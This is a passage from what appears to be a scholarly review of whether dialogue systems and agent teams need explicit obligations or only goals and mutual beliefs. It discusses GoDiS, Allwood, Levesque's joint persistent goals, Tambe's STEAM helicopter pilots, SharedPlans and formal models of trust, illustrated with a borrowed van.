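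Evasions reveal another weakness in the list of questions. Suppose GoDiS asks a customer where she wants to fly from, and she replies, "As cheap as possible." The reply doesn't answer the question, but the program was going to ask about price anyway. Under the published rules, it puts the price question on top of the stack, treats her words as the answer and removes that question. The airport question stays underneath. This is sensible with a customer, but at a press conference it could mean crediting a minister with a good answer to a question the reporter had not yet asked. Lascarides and Asher, in *The Interpretation of Questions in Dialogue*, propose tracking which issues each speaker has publicly taken on. Such a record could show that the minister had not taken up the reporter's question.

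A list of open questions also leaves out who had the right to ask. "Where were you last night?" produces the same entry whether it comes from a detective, an employer or a stranger on a train. Allwood (1994) argues in *Obligations and Options in Dialogue* that power and authority can turn an expectation of a reply into a fairly strong obligation. A subordinate or very polite hearer stops considering whether she is willing to do what the speaker wants, only whether she can. Larsson has to allow for something similar, and suggests calling it a difference in "decision rights". A travel agent's customer can choose a flight alone, whereas two people buying furniture together must both agree.

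Allwood gives obligations to both the sender and the receiver. The sender should have the attitude she expresses, have grounds for it, and consider whether the receiver can handle what she wants from him. If she asks a question, she should want the information, need it, and believe that the receiver can provide it. The receiver should evaluate whether he is willing and able to continue, to understand, and to do what she wants, and then show the result in his response.

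In Allwood's example, a user tells a telephone directory program that he would like information about Korean restaurants. The program has to report that it has none listed in Gothenburg, but its offer to look for another kind of restaurant is optional. A list of open questions roughly represents the receiver's obligations but not the sender's, since it would contain the same question whether the caller wanted a restaurant or was playing a prank.

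Where people expect a response, Allwood counts "no response" as a response too. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could break the obligation to respond by keeping quiet. The remark makes more sense if it means that the questioner learns from silence that the other person may not want to continue. She can learn this only if she expects a reply, but the other person doesn't have to be obliged to give one.

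Allwood says he chose the word "obligation" mainly for methodological reasons, because it makes a strong claim that later work can weaken. He points to a weaker notion, which Harry Bunt called "reactive pressure" in 1993. If a question only exerts pressure, it pushes the hearer to reply, but she breaks no rule by resisting. In most conversations, pressure and obligation would lead to the same replies. Pressure seems to better describe the case of the stranger on the train, whom it is acceptable to ignore, but it does not explain why the detective, or a friend, could complain about being ignored.

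### Measuring evasion in political interviews

Political interviews include reluctant speakers, unlike travel and route-planning dialogues. In a 1997 BBC interview, Jeremy Paxman asked the former home secretary Michael Howard about a dozen times whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service, and Howard never gave a plain yes or no. *A Computational Model of Non-Cooperation in Natural Language Dialogue* (Plüss, 2014) uses this interview as an example. It represents what interviewers and interviewees should do at each point as discourse obligations, and measures non-cooperation by their failures to meet them. These failures include asking inappropriate questions, avoiding adequate answers and volunteering irrelevant information, so interviewers can be uncooperative too.

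Annotators first divided each turn in transcripts of broadcast interviews into segments and labelled what each segment did, then selected features of its content. Plüss measured how far the annotators agreed on where to divide the turns and how to label the segments. A program compared the annotations with the rules and calculated a degree of cooperation for each participant. In an online survey, volunteers also judged the participants' behaviour, and Plüss tested whether their judgements correlated with the calculated scores.

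The survey is more direct evidence about obligation than the scores are. Paxman's repetitions show that the question was still open, but an interviewer who only wanted the answer would also have repeated it. The volunteers were outside the conversation and had nothing to gain from a reply. If their judgements correspond to departures from the rules, the rules capture a standard that onlookers recognise.

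But annotators have to judge the content of a reply, and they may apply the same standard as the volunteers. The scores and the survey would then agree partly because both depend on people's sense of what counts as a proper answer. A viewer could also call Howard uncooperative without blaming him, if they thought he was entitled to be.

A list of open questions could supply part of Plüss's measure. Counting the questions still open at the end would detect Howard's failure to answer, but not an interviewer who asks a question that isn't allowed or a guest who volunteers irrelevant information. To detect those, a program needs rules about what each role permits and requires.

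Plüss also designed artificial interviewers and interviewees, with a setting for how often they favour their private goals over their obligations. In TRAINS-93, by contrast, obligations always came first. But a frequency is a crude way to model this choice, because a practised politician judges each question, evading those that would hurt him and answering the rest.

### Whether regular replies show an obligation

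People reply quickly in ordinary conversation. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed responses to yes–no questions in informal talk in ten languages, some spoken by millions and others by small indigenous communities. In all ten, speakers generally avoided both talking over each other and leaving long silences. Each language's average gap was within a quarter of a second of the average for all ten. Answers also tended to come sooner than responses that didn't answer the question. These timings cover only questions that got a response, so they don't show how often questions get none.

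People probably seldom deliberate about whether to reply when the gaps are this short. That is awkward for a theory in which every hearer works out the speaker's goal and then decides whether to adopt it, but not for a theory of habit or for Traum and Allen's idea that people learn the rule as children.

The speed and regularity of people's replies cannot show whether they reply from habit or obligation, because either can produce the same behaviour. Most drivers stop at red lights out of habit, but they are also obliged to stop. A driver who usually hums at red lights breaks a habit if she doesn't hum one day, but nobody will ask her to explain. Traum and Allen's claim that others can hold a violator to account is about what happens after someone fails to reply. To test it, researchers would need to record how often the questioner complains and how often the silent person apologises or offers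 an excuse, then compare this with what happens when someone breaks a mere habit.

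## Can shared goals and mutual beliefs hold a team together?

Members of a team share a project, unlike a stranger who asks the time and the person he stops, so an account built from goals and beliefs ought to work better for teams than for strangers. The most exact account of this kind is the joint persistent goal, which Levesque and colleagues defined in a logic with symbols for belief, goals, action and time but none for obligation. They derive from the definition that a member who privately learns that the job is finished or hopeless has to tell the others, which looks very much like a duty.

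### Two cars

Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate, but they aren't a team. Levesque and colleagues compare them with two drivers in convoy, one leading and the other following until he knows his way home. In one model of joint intention, each driver in the convoy intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed roughly this model in 1988, and Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner had a similar one.

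The model fails when one driver learns something privately. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he must give up his intention to lead him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. If the follower recognises the road, he has what he wanted and can pull over to look at the scenery, whatever the leader thinks.

Considerate drivers have trouble too, because each must allow that the other may have learned something. When the leader makes a turn, the follower may wrongly conclude that the leader is lost and make other plans. When the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way and drive on. Even if the leader would in fact stop, the follower may not know this and may be afraid to pull over. Such doubts about what the other driver believes can continue to any depth. The paper concludes that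 individual intentions are not enough to make a convoy.

In a real convoy, the leader signals when to start, the two drivers keep each other in sight, and the follower signals once he knows his way. Until then, the leader assumes the follower is still behind him. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition that would imply all of this, so that the drivers would not have to agree on each item beforehand.

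### From one agent's goal to a team's

They start with a single agent. She has a *persistent goal* p, relative to a condition q, when:

1. she believes that p is not yet true;
2. she wants p to become true;
3. she goes on wanting this until she believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

The condition q is the agent's reason for having the goal. Someone looking for paint because she wants to paint a fence can stop looking once she no longer wants to paint it.

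The obvious way to extend this to two agents is to replace belief with mutual belief throughout, but the resulting definition fails when one agent privately finds out that p is hopeless. It requires the two to mutually believe that both want p until they mutually believe that p is achieved, hopeless or no longer called for. The agent who finds out drops the goal at once, so they no longer mutually believe that both want p. But her partner doesn't know that p is hopeless, so they don't yet mutually believe it. So the definition was never satisfied. In the paper's words, "there cannot have been a JPG [joint persistent goal] to start with".

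To repair this, Levesque and colleagues introduce a *weak goal*. A member has p as a weak goal, relative to her partner, in any one of three situations:

- she does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- she believes that p is true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually;
- she believes that p will never be true, and wants the two of them to believe that mutually.

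Two agents then have a *joint persistent goal* when they mutually believe that p is not yet true, mutually believe that both want it, and will go on mutually believing that each has it at least as a weak goal until one of three mutual beliefs ends the matter. In symbols:

JPG(p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

MB(p) means that the pair mutually believe p, MG(p) that they mutually believe that both want p, and WMG(p) that they mutually believe that both have p as a weak goal. The formula □¬p means that p will never be true. UNTIL [A] B means that B stays true at least until A becomes true.

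The derivation of the duty to inform is short. Suppose that the leader of the convoy discovers that he doesn't know the way.

1. He believes that the convoy will never succeed, so he stops wanting it to. Strictly, the joint persistent goal is over, because it requires each member to have the goal individually.
2. The follower has noticed nothing, so they don't yet mutually believe that the convoy has failed. None of the three endings has occurred.
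3. The UNTIL clause therefore still requires the leader to have a weak goal.
4. For someone who thinks the goal hopeless, the only available weak goal is to make this mutually believed.
5. He keeps that goal until he succeeds, which makes it a persistent goal.

A parallel theorem applies when a member finds that the goal has been achieved. Both theorems assume that she will not change her mind about what she has found, and the theory assumes that she can always communicate successfully with her partner.

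Levesque and colleagues include the goal of informing the partner in their definition of a weak goal, so their theorems partly restate what they assumed. The theorems also establish that this goal lasts, and that a member can't quit merely because she suspects that her partner has quit. These results also bear on contracts. Levesque and colleagues point out that a contractor must be prepared to *show* that she has done the work, which is why contracts usually specify something she can hand over. A contract that required someone merely to think about something would be strange.

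A *joint intention* is a joint persistent goal of having done something together, with the members mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. It does not commit anyone to doing her own part whatever the others do. If two people are lifting a piano and one can't manage his end, the other may refuse to lift hers. But because the members must keep believing that they are acting together, the definition predicts that they will say "Ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. In *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity*, Levesque uses joint intention to explain confirmations and requests for clarification in recorded conversations about a task. This gives the goal-based account another explanation of why people respond to each other, at least when they are working together. Traum objects that the explanation leaves out how a goal of mutual belief turns into an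 intention to confirm, and how a listener recognises a confirmation.

### Helicopter pilots that forgot to tell each other

The theory found a practical use in the 1990s. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, describes simulated helicopter pilots built for military training exercises. The first versions followed coordination plans that programmers had written by hand for each situation. These worked with two or three pilots, but failed in many ways as the teams grew:

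- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others and set off without them.
- Another destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour around it.

Tambe's team first tried adding more special cases, but they could find out which ones they needed only by watching new failures. In 1997 he published an alternative called STEAM, a set of 283 general rules based on joint intentions. Before any team activity starts, the leader broadcasts a request and the others confirm one by one. A pilot can then end the activity only by updating the team's shared beliefs. If it privately learns something that ends the activity, it acquires a goal of telling the others. For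 example, a pilot that spots a tank on the route broadcasts that the flight plan is cancelled and gives the tank's position, and the company evades it together.

STEAM also records how the team's task depends on each member's role. If a task needs both scouts and attackers and nobody is assigned to scout, the pilots infer that the task is unachievable as it stands, and a subgroup capable of scouting volunteers for the role. This goes beyond the joint persistent goal, which requires members to report a failure but doesn't specify how they should recover from it.

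Reporting everything would have swamped the radio, so STEAM adds a test. A pilot sends a message only if

τ × C(miscoordination) > C(message),

where τ is the probability that its teammates don't already know, and the two costs are those of acting out of step and of sending the message. In clear weather, pilots do not report passing a landmark, since everyone can see it and little depends on it. They do report tanks, which the others can probably see too, because a mistake about a tank would be expensive.

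Tambe compared this "balanced" team with a "cautious" one that always communicated and a "reckless" one that communicated only when the stakes were high. In six variations of the attack mission with four helicopters, the balanced team succeeded every time. So did the cautious team, but it sent ten to twenty times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters its simulation could no longer keep up with real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position even under normal conditions. On a transport mission, it succeeded with one or two messages, but failed when Tambe made some of the helicopters late.

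The general rules also carried over to new tasks. The transport pilots reused all 283, and a simulated football team reused 110. Tambe estimated that special-case plans would have needed well over a hundred extra operators just to match the selective communication in the attack mission. He did not build that version, but the earlier failures make his estimate believable.

For teams like these, STEAM is good evidence that a working system needs no separate record of obligations. But the pilots have no private aims, and a pilot that disagrees with its leader's choice of activity conforms anyway. The commander flew home alone only because it lacked a rule for telling the others, not because it was deserting them. Tambe's results therefore show that the theory prevents misunderstandings among loyal members, which is the problem in the convoy example, but they do not show what happens when a member's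 own interests change.

The message test also changes the supposed duty to inform. Tambe argues that the theory requires members to aim at mutual belief, not to send messages, so a pilot may keep quiet when the others probably know already. That is sensible, but under the test the pilot also keeps quiet when they probably don't know, if their ignorance would harm the team less than sending the message would, so no member is entitled to be told.

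### Dinner for four

Grosz and Sidner's theory of SharedPlans was meant to describe people planning together without assuming any irreducible joint intention. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, found several problems with the original version. It assumed that every joint action divides directly into individual ones, it could not describe partners who know only part of what to do, and it did not require anyone to be committed to a partner's success.

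Grosz and Kraus's main example is a dinner that Kate and Dan make for two friends. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate intends *to* make the appetizer. Under the revised theory, she also intends *that* the two of them make dinner and *that* Dan be able to make his lasagna, so she won't take the pan he needs. They don't need to know the details of each other's recipes or have the same motive. Kate may want to avoid being hungry, while Dan wants them to have fun together. Grosz and Kraus say that the whole shared plan reduces to individual intentions plus beliefs and mutual beliefs.

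Suppose that Kate finds she can't make the appetizer but still intends that they make dinner. She then considers anything that would help, including telling Dan. The theory predicts the same behaviour as a joint persistent goal, but derives it from her wish for the dinner to succeed. If she stops caring about the dinner and wants to leave, that wish no longer gives her a reason to tell him. According to Grosz and Kraus, she will tell Dan if she has some other intention "which obligates it to some or all members of the group", where "it" is the agent who is leaving. They do not derive that intention from the shared plan, so their theory, though built from intentions and beliefs, has to use the notion of obligation to explain why she would tell him.

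Allwood and colleagues report that Grosz and Kraus complain that team members in Cohen and Levesque's theory cannot opt out without telling their partners. If "cannot" means "are not allowed to", the complaint is odd, since most people would think this a good rule. But the theory contains no rules for members to break, only a definition that does not fit someone who leaves without telling her partners.

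In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger later added obligations to SharedPlans explicitly. Once a group has decided something, each member is obliged to bring her intentions into line with the decision, and she may not change an intention about the group's activity on her own. Their design for a software agent includes a store labelled "Group Decisions and Obligations". If a band agrees to play on Friday, each agent records the decision there, and a separate component then creates the intention to play. Grosz and Hunsberger kept individual intentions as the building blocks but found it useful to record what the group's decisions require as well. They provide no component to deal with a musician who doesn't turn up, so the record mainly keeps everyone's intentions up to date.

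### Ann changes her mind

Levesque and colleagues say their theory provides a basis for formalising the commitment behind contracts and treaties, so it is fair to apply it to Ann and the van. At noon, she and Ben both want the van back by six, and they mutually believe that they both want this. By half past three, she has decided to take the removal job.

Whether they had a joint persistent goal at noon depends on the UNTIL clause, which is about the future. In the table, p is "the van is back at Ben's by six".

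| Ann at half past three | Does she have a weak goal? | Was there a joint persistent goal at noon? |
|---|---|---|
| The van has broken down for the day, and she means to tell Ben | Yes | Yes, and it ends when both believe that p is hopeless |
| She believes that her brother has already returned the van, and wants to let Ben know | Yes | Yes, and it lasts until they agree about where the van is |
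| She has decided to keep the van until nine, and means to tell Ben | Yes, because she now believes that p will never be true | Yes, and it ends when Ben believes her |
| She has decided to keep the van until nine, and does not mean to tell Ben | No | No |

The case in the last row is the central objection to the theory. Ann no longer wants p, does not believe it is true, and has no wish to let Ben know that it never will be, so she fails all three tests for a weak goal. Ben still expects the van, so none of the three mutual beliefs that could end a joint goal exists either. The UNTIL clause is therefore false. Because that clause had to hold at noon, Ann and Ben had no joint persistent goal then, and by this definition Ann has not broken a commitment. Levesque and colleagues rejected their own first definition by the same reasoning. The weak goal avoids the problem when a member's beliefs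 change, but not when she stops wanting the goal and keeps quiet about it.

The third row is almost as awkward. Levesque and colleagues speak of a goal being "impossible", but their formula requires only that the agent believe it will never come true, and Ann can come to believe that just by deciding to keep the van. If she rings Ben to say so and he believes her, the joint persistent goal ends as properly as if the van had broken down. But Ben has only been told of her decision and has not agreed to release her, so he is still entitled to the van at six.

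In the original story Ann could not reach Ben by phone, a case the theory sets aside. If the theory is extended to cover it, whether she and Ben had a joint commitment at noon depends on whether she still intends to reach him later in the afternoon. It is strange for a commitment to depend on something neither of them could have known at noon.

The escape condition q does not solve the problem. If q is "Ben has not released Ann", the joint goal rightly ends when both believe that he has released her. But he hasn't, so the condition makes no difference to what happened at half past three. If q is instead "Ann still wants to return the van", she can escape too easily. In the later version of the theory that Allwood and colleagues and Tambe describe, a member who privately finds that q is false must aim to make this mutually believed. A promise would then bind Ann only until she changed her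 mind and told Ben. If she didn't bother to tell him, she would have no weak goal, and the commitment would again turn out never to have existed.

Tambe's summary eases the difficulty a little, because it only requires the members to *believe* mutually that their weak goals will last. If Ann was sincere at noon, she and Ben did believe this, so they had a joint persistent goal and later lost it. But on this account, the only thing that went wrong was that their shared prediction turned out to be false. Allwood and colleagues' summary also requires the prediction to be true, which brings back the original difficulty.

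### The member who never meant it

Allwood and colleagues raise the case of someone who only pretends to join a team. Suppose Ann planned from the start to keep the van all evening and told Ben whatever would persuade him. They never both wanted the van back by six, so they had no joint persistent goal under any version of the definition. Yet an insincere promise seems to bind her at least as much as a sincere one. Allwood and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot represent what a member owes under an agreement when her own goals conflict with it.

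They do credit the theory with some of what they call ethical consideration, one of their four requirements for ideal cooperation, because members give each other correct information about the goal and avoid making each other's part in it impossible. But members respond only to the goals assumed for the team, not to what each of them actually wants, and their consideration consists entirely of further goals of their own. The theory also doesn't explain how a member can find out whether she is in a team.

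Levesque and colleagues concede much of this. They write that if one party is suspicious of the other's goals, there is no joint commitment, even if the other party thinks there is. Suspicion at any level rules it out, including a belief that one's partner thinks one is suspicious. This may be true of treaties, their illustration, because a pact between suspicious governments tends to be fragile, but it is not true of debts. If Ben lends Ann the van but privately doubts that she will be on time, she still owes it to him at six, and banks lend money every day to people they have doubts about. People can therefore owe each other things without meeting the condition the theory describes for working together well.

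### Traum's plans with obligations built in

Traum agrees that teamwork involves more than a collection of individual intentions, but he adds obligations where the others add mutual beliefs. A group, in his definition, is executing a multi-agent plan when:

1. each member is carrying out her own part, and treats the other members' actions as conditions that her part depends on;
2. each member is obliged to the others to perform her own actions.

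If Ann and Ben have such a plan at noon, Ann's change of mind makes the first condition false, so they are no longer executing the plan. The second condition still holds, because an obligation to Ben lasts until he releases her. The definition therefore fits the natural description of the afternoon, which is that they had an arrangement, Ann abandoned it, and she still owes Ben the van. It fits the case of the insincere Ann equally well if her promise created the obligation regardless of what she privately meant to do.

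The obligation also gives Ann a reason to call Ben, since only he can release her. Traum uses it to explain reports of success too, but this is less convincing, because a member who has done everything she was obliged to do needs no release, and her obligation to act does not oblige her to report. Levesque and colleagues explain these reports better, since a member with a weak goal wants her partner to know that the job is done.

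Traum doesn't require mutual belief, although he accepts that teams may need it when they adopt or repair a plan. In the convoy example, they seem to need it more often. Two drivers can be obliged to each other and still misread a turn or a breakdown, and the follower with the failing engine will be afraid to pull over unless he expects the leader to understand. A designer who expects drivers both to lose interest and to get confused could reasonably include obligations for the first problem and mutual beliefs for the second.

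His definition also leaves open where the obligations come from. In the van example they come from a promise, and Traum has a rule for promises. But people who start acting together without saying anything have made no promise, and philosophers such as Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert disagree about whether they owe each other anything.

### Is it rational to stay?

Levesque and colleagues defend their theory in two ways. First, they argue that team members do better by persisting. A member can reasonably keep working even when her partner may have stopped, because she can count on him to tell her if the goal is hopeless. If members quit whenever they had doubts, the project would collapse. Levesque and colleagues compare this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

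This is a good answer to the convoy, where each driver is uncertain about the other. It does not help with the van, because Ann knows that Ben has kept his side of the arrangement, and she would still rather have the money. The Prisoner's Dilemma explains why two people would want to be committed in advance, but in it each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. To show that Ann should return the van, the defender must add something to her goals, such as wanting to borrow it again. The argument then fails whenever the job pays enough to outweigh the added goal.

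Their other defence is more modest. They admit that the account offers no way to avoid deception or to recognise a true commitment, but say that it states "what believing in a commitment amounts to". This defence survives the objections fairly well. At noon, Ben believes that Ann will go on wanting to return the van, or at least wanting to tell him if it can't be done. That belief explains why he lends it to her and makes no other plans for the evening, whether or not she is sincere. A program deciding whether to rely on another program might need only a belief of this kind.

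It does not explain why Ben can complain at seven o'clock, because a false prediction alone gives him no grounds for complaint. A reductionist who wants to supply those grounds has to look at how Ben got his belief, since Ann gave it to him on purpose.

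## Are ethical behaviour and trust more than shared purpose and good prediction?

Tambe's helicopter pilots worked together on shared goals and mutual beliefs alone, but they were loyal by design. Allwood and colleagues think that people need more than this. They treat cooperation as a matter of degree, and say that two people cooperate ideally when they meet four requirements:

1. They take each other into *cognitive consideration*, which roughly means thinking about each other and includes predicting what the other will do.
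2. They have a *joint purpose*.
3. They take each other into *ethical consideration*.
4. They *trust* each other to do all of this.

Allwood and colleagues say people show minimum coordination when they think about each other. Even enemies do this, because it is hard to hurt someone effectively otherwise. Coordination with a joint purpose is collaboration, a category in which they include joint persistent goals and SharedPlans. One person can supply the purpose, as when Ben decides to follow an order from Ann, but both must know about it and have adopted it. Allwood and colleagues reserve "cooperation" in the full sense for people who also treat each other ethically and trust each other.

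### Three maxims

Ethical consideration means following three maxims, each of which has a weaker and a stronger version.

| What the maxim protects | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Try not to force the other person | Make it possible for her to act freely |
| Motives | Try not to stop her pursuing her own aims, and so try not to hurt her | Help her pursue them, and make it possible for her to seek pleasure |
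| Rationality | Try not to stop her reasoning and acting successfully | Make it possible for her to do so |

The maxim about rationality rules out lying, because people who act on false information tend to fail. The maxim about freedom explains some politeness: "Could you pass me the salt?" is politer than "Pass me the salt" because it leaves the hearer more room to refuse. Allwood (2007), in *Cooperation, Competition, Conflict and Communication*, matches the two versions to two forms of the golden rule: not treating others as we would hate to be treated, and treating them as we would like to be treated. Allwood also points out that competitors may treat each other ethically, although their goals cannot both succeed. Two salespeople trying to outsell each other can still refrain from lying, so ethical consideration does not depend on a joint purpose.

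Ethical behaviour could still consist of goals. Allwood and colleagues agree that it involves ethical goals, but they also connect it with general obligations, which they say "may persist" when the desire to behave ethically changes, sometimes backed by social sanctions. They assert this rather than argue for it, and some of their own explanations appeal to self-interest instead. They say that the golden rule helps to put ethics into practice because people you hurt might hurt you later. Allwood (2007) even suggests treating others as if they might one day be your boss. This is a good reason to be polite to a colleague, but a weak reason to give honest directions to a tourist you will never see again. If fear of retaliation were the only reason people followed the maxims, a theory of goals and predictions would fully explain their behaviour.

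The maxims also do not determine whether Ann or Ben should give way over the van, because they apply equally to both. Ann obstructs Ben's plans for the evening by keeping it until nine, and she leaves him with false information by not telling him. But Ben also obstructs Ann's plans by wanting it back at six, since she loses the better-paid job. The stronger version would even require him to help her take it. An earlier version, in *Notes on Dialog and Cooperation* (Allwood, 1997), only ruled out hurting each other and did not mention people's other motives. This makes the clash less obvious, but it also makes it less clear what Ann does wrong if Ben merely has to rearrange his evening. Ann should give way because the van is Ben's and she promised to return it, and a model of two considerate people would have to record those facts separately.

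### A travel agent and two sisters

Allwood and colleagues distinguish obligations that come from general ethics, from a person's role, and from particular things people say. They illustrate roles with a recording from a Swedish travel agency. A customer gets the agent's attention and says only "flights to Paris". The agent asks whether the customer wants a return ticket, repeats the question when the customer doesn't catch it, and then asks about the month of travel.

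When a customer at a travel agency says "flights to Paris", the words count as a request, and the agent has to provide the information if he can, because that is his job. The same words would puzzle people at a bus stop. The agent's obligations are the customer's rights, and the customer has fewer obligations, mainly to be polite and to tell the agent enough for him to do his work.

GoDiS handled the same words with a ready-made list of questions about trips, and its designers had in effect built the agent's role into that list. Allwood and colleagues accept that designers can "hardwire" the requirements of such a conventional activity, but expect the resulting program to cope badly when the activity changes. If a customer said somebody had just stolen her passport, a human agent would know that selling her a ticket was no longer the main thing he ought to do.

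Their other recording is of two sisters quarrelling at home. One picks up the other's Walkman. The owner asks her to leave it alone, and she refuses. The owner yells at her not to throw it down, and she replies, very slowly, that there is no danger because it is so old anyway, although it is two days old. The owner starts singing, and her sister tells her to stop because she is disgusting.

Neither sister has a role that obliges her to do what the other wants, so in Allwood and colleagues' analysis each request creates only the usual obligation to evaluate it and respond, which a refusal satisfies. This seems right about the request, but the sister holding the Walkman presumably ought to put it down anyway, because it isn't hers. Allwood and colleagues' table lists only the obligations that each remark introduces, so a program that relied on it would treat refusing to return someone's property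 like refusing to lend one's own.

The quarrel also bears on their larger claim that conversation needs ethics and trust to be coherent. In their view, people can always answer a question with "shut up" but don't do so more often because they generally consider each other, and so go along with what the speaker wants unless they have a reason not to. Yet the sisters mostly reply to the point even while trying to annoy each other. Wanting to be understood is enough to explain this, since an insult works better if it fits what the other person has just said.

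Allwood and colleagues find traces of ethics even here. They think the sisters' bond lets them neglect obligations they would have towards strangers, while a basic trust limits how much they hurt each other. They may be right, but we can't tell from nine short remarks whether the sisters hold back because of trust or because a parent can hear them.

### Evacuating Pacifica

Allwood and colleagues test their analysis on a conversation between a person and TRIPS, a program that helps plan transport. The user has to evacuate everyone on the island of Pacifica to the city of Delta. She asks for a map, and the program displays one. She then asks where the people are, which the program mistakes for an instruction to "clear the people". It replies that it is afraid it didn't understand, and she repeats the question.

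The analysis gives the program much the same obligations as the travel agent, but Allwood and colleagues doubt that a program can have obligations except metaphorically. They suggest that having rights and obligations requires a relation to another agent that also has them. If the program has none, the user has no obligations to it. She does have rights and obligations in relation to the people who built and provided the program, and can expect it to be competent and courteous.

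They still see no reason why a program could not show some ethical consideration and trust, which they find no stranger than giving it beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a program falls short of the maxim about freedom if its menu leaves out an option that the user wants and that would have been easy to include.

Allwood and colleagues' advice to represent obligations and trust directly could be sound even if no program owes anybody anything, but the TRIPS conversation does not test it. They labelled the remarks afterwards, which shows that their vocabulary fits the conversation, but did not compare programs with and without obligations. Kristiina Jokinen, one of the three, had built a system that used the speaker's and hearer's obligations to filter its possible replies. It handled only requests for factual information, and its rules did not specify how different obligations affect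 one another.

### Why Ben expects the van back

Two people could share a purpose and treat each other well while each wrongly believed that the other was doing neither. Allwood and colleagues require trust for ideal cooperation to exclude such cases. For them, trusting someone means believing that she takes you into cognitive and ethical consideration and works for the joint purpose. They mean trust in the whole person, which Allwood contrasts with trusting a carpenter to renovate a room but not to carry a large, uncounted sum of cash to the bank.

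They also distinguish kinds of trust by the motive one expects the other person to have. Ben might expect the van back for any of three reasons, and the table compares them under two changes in Ann's situation.

| Ben's reason for expecting the van | A better-paid job comes up | Ann is moving abroad, and nobody else knows about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| She will want to borrow it again | Fails if the job is worth more to her than future loans | Fails |
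| She fears what people will do if she keeps it | Holds if that would cost her more than the job pays | Fails |
| She cares about treating him properly | Holds | Holds |

Allwood and colleagues say that it can be reasonable to trust even an enemy to do what is in his interest, but that this trust should end when his interests change. Fear of sanctions can make someone behave well against her own wishes, but only while she thinks sanctions are likely. The trust they consider ideal does not rely on self-interest or fear of sanctions.

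A reductionist can accept everything in this table. Ann's conscience may be a more stable motive than her wish to borrow the van, but Ben is still predicting what she will do from what he thinks she cares about. She might also act against her conscience if the job paid enough. But if she wants to treat Ben properly, she has a view about what she owes him, so Ben still uses the concept of obligation when he predicts what she will do.

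### Formal definitions of trust

Some economists have treated trust as just a probability. Oliver Williamson argued that, in commerce, calling an accepted risk "trust" adds nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, reply that a father worried about the boy walking his daughter home asks about the boy's character, upbringing and morals, not for a probability, and that his estimate of the risk depends on the answers.

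They analyse trust as a set of beliefs, held by someone with a goal. For Ben to trust Ann to return the van, he must want it back and believe that:

- she is able to return it (competence);
- she will actually do so (disposition);
- he needs her to, or is better off relying on her (dependence);
- he will get the van back as a result (fulfilment);
- she has decided to return it (willingness);
- she will not change her mind (persistence);
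- she knows that she can do it (self-confidence).

They calculate a degree of trust from the strength of some of these beliefs, together with a belief about outside circumstances:

trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Suppose Ben gives three of these a strength of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The product is about 0.36 whichever one is weak, so Ben can't tell from this single probability which problem to address. If the weak one is opportunity, perhaps because of roadworks, he can suggest another route. If it is persistence, he needs to do something about Ann's motivation or lend the van to somebody else. The formula also assumes that the four are independent, but they may not be, since an easy journey could make Ann less likely to change her mind. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage, so Ben might refuse to lend an irreplaceable van even to someone he trusts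 almost completely.

Later, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in *Trust*, called for a "non-reductive" definition. They object to reducing trust to something as simple as reciprocity, but their own earlier definition builds it from beliefs and goals, so this call does not put them on the side of Allwood and colleagues. The seven beliefs do not include the belief that Ann *ought* to return the van; her morals matter as evidence that she will.

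Jones (2002), in *On the concept of trust*, puts obligation into the definition. Trust has two core parts, a belief that some rule applies and a belief that the other person will conform to it. The rule can be a mere regularity. If Ben's neighbour always mows on Saturdays, Ben may trust him to mow this Saturday, and if he doesn't, Ben has seen an exception. If the rule is an obligation, failing to conform is a violation. Jones, in *Trust revisited*, writes the two beliefs for this case as:

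B<sub>x</sub> O E<sub>y</sub> Z

B<sub>x</sub> (O E<sub>y</sub> Z → E<sub>y</sub> Z)

Here B<sub>x</sub> means that x believes what follows, O means that what follows is obligatory, and E<sub>y</sub>Z means that y brings about Z. Ben believes that Ann is obliged to return the van, and that if she is obliged to, she will. He could have the first belief without the second, as people do when they lend money to an unreliable relative. Ben trusts a doctor in the same way, because he believes the doctor will meet the standards that come with the role.

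Unlike Castelfranchi and Falcone, Jones does not think trust requires the truster to have a relevant goal. Someone who believes a speaker's claim that Norwegians eat rotten fish trusts the speaker on that point, even if she has no plans that depend on it. Jones allows that trust may also require the truster to have something at stake, but would represent this separately, as what she believes is in her interests.

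Jones's formulas explain why Ben could regard a late van as a violation and not just a surprise, but they use O without defining it, so a reductionist still has to explain O. The formulas also leave out motive. Suppose Ben believes that Ann owes him the van and will bring it back, but only because her next customer lives on his street. He has both beliefs, so by Jones's definition he trusts her, even though he doesn't think her obligation affects what she does. Allwood and colleagues would not count this as the kind of trust they mean.

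Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, uses neither the truster's beliefs nor the trustee's motives. Singh writes T<sub>x,y</sub>(r, u) when x trusts y to bring about u if r happens, and C<sub>y,x</sub>(r, u) when y has a social commitment to x to do the same. If you push a dollar across the counter in a coffee shop, r has happened, and you now trust the barista to give you a coffee. Singh treats trust and commitment as separate but corresponding relations, and proposes rules that link them, including:

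C<sub>y,x</sub>(r, u) → T<sub>x,y</sub>(r, u)

T<sub>x,y</sub>(r, u) → C<sub>y,x</sub>(r, u)

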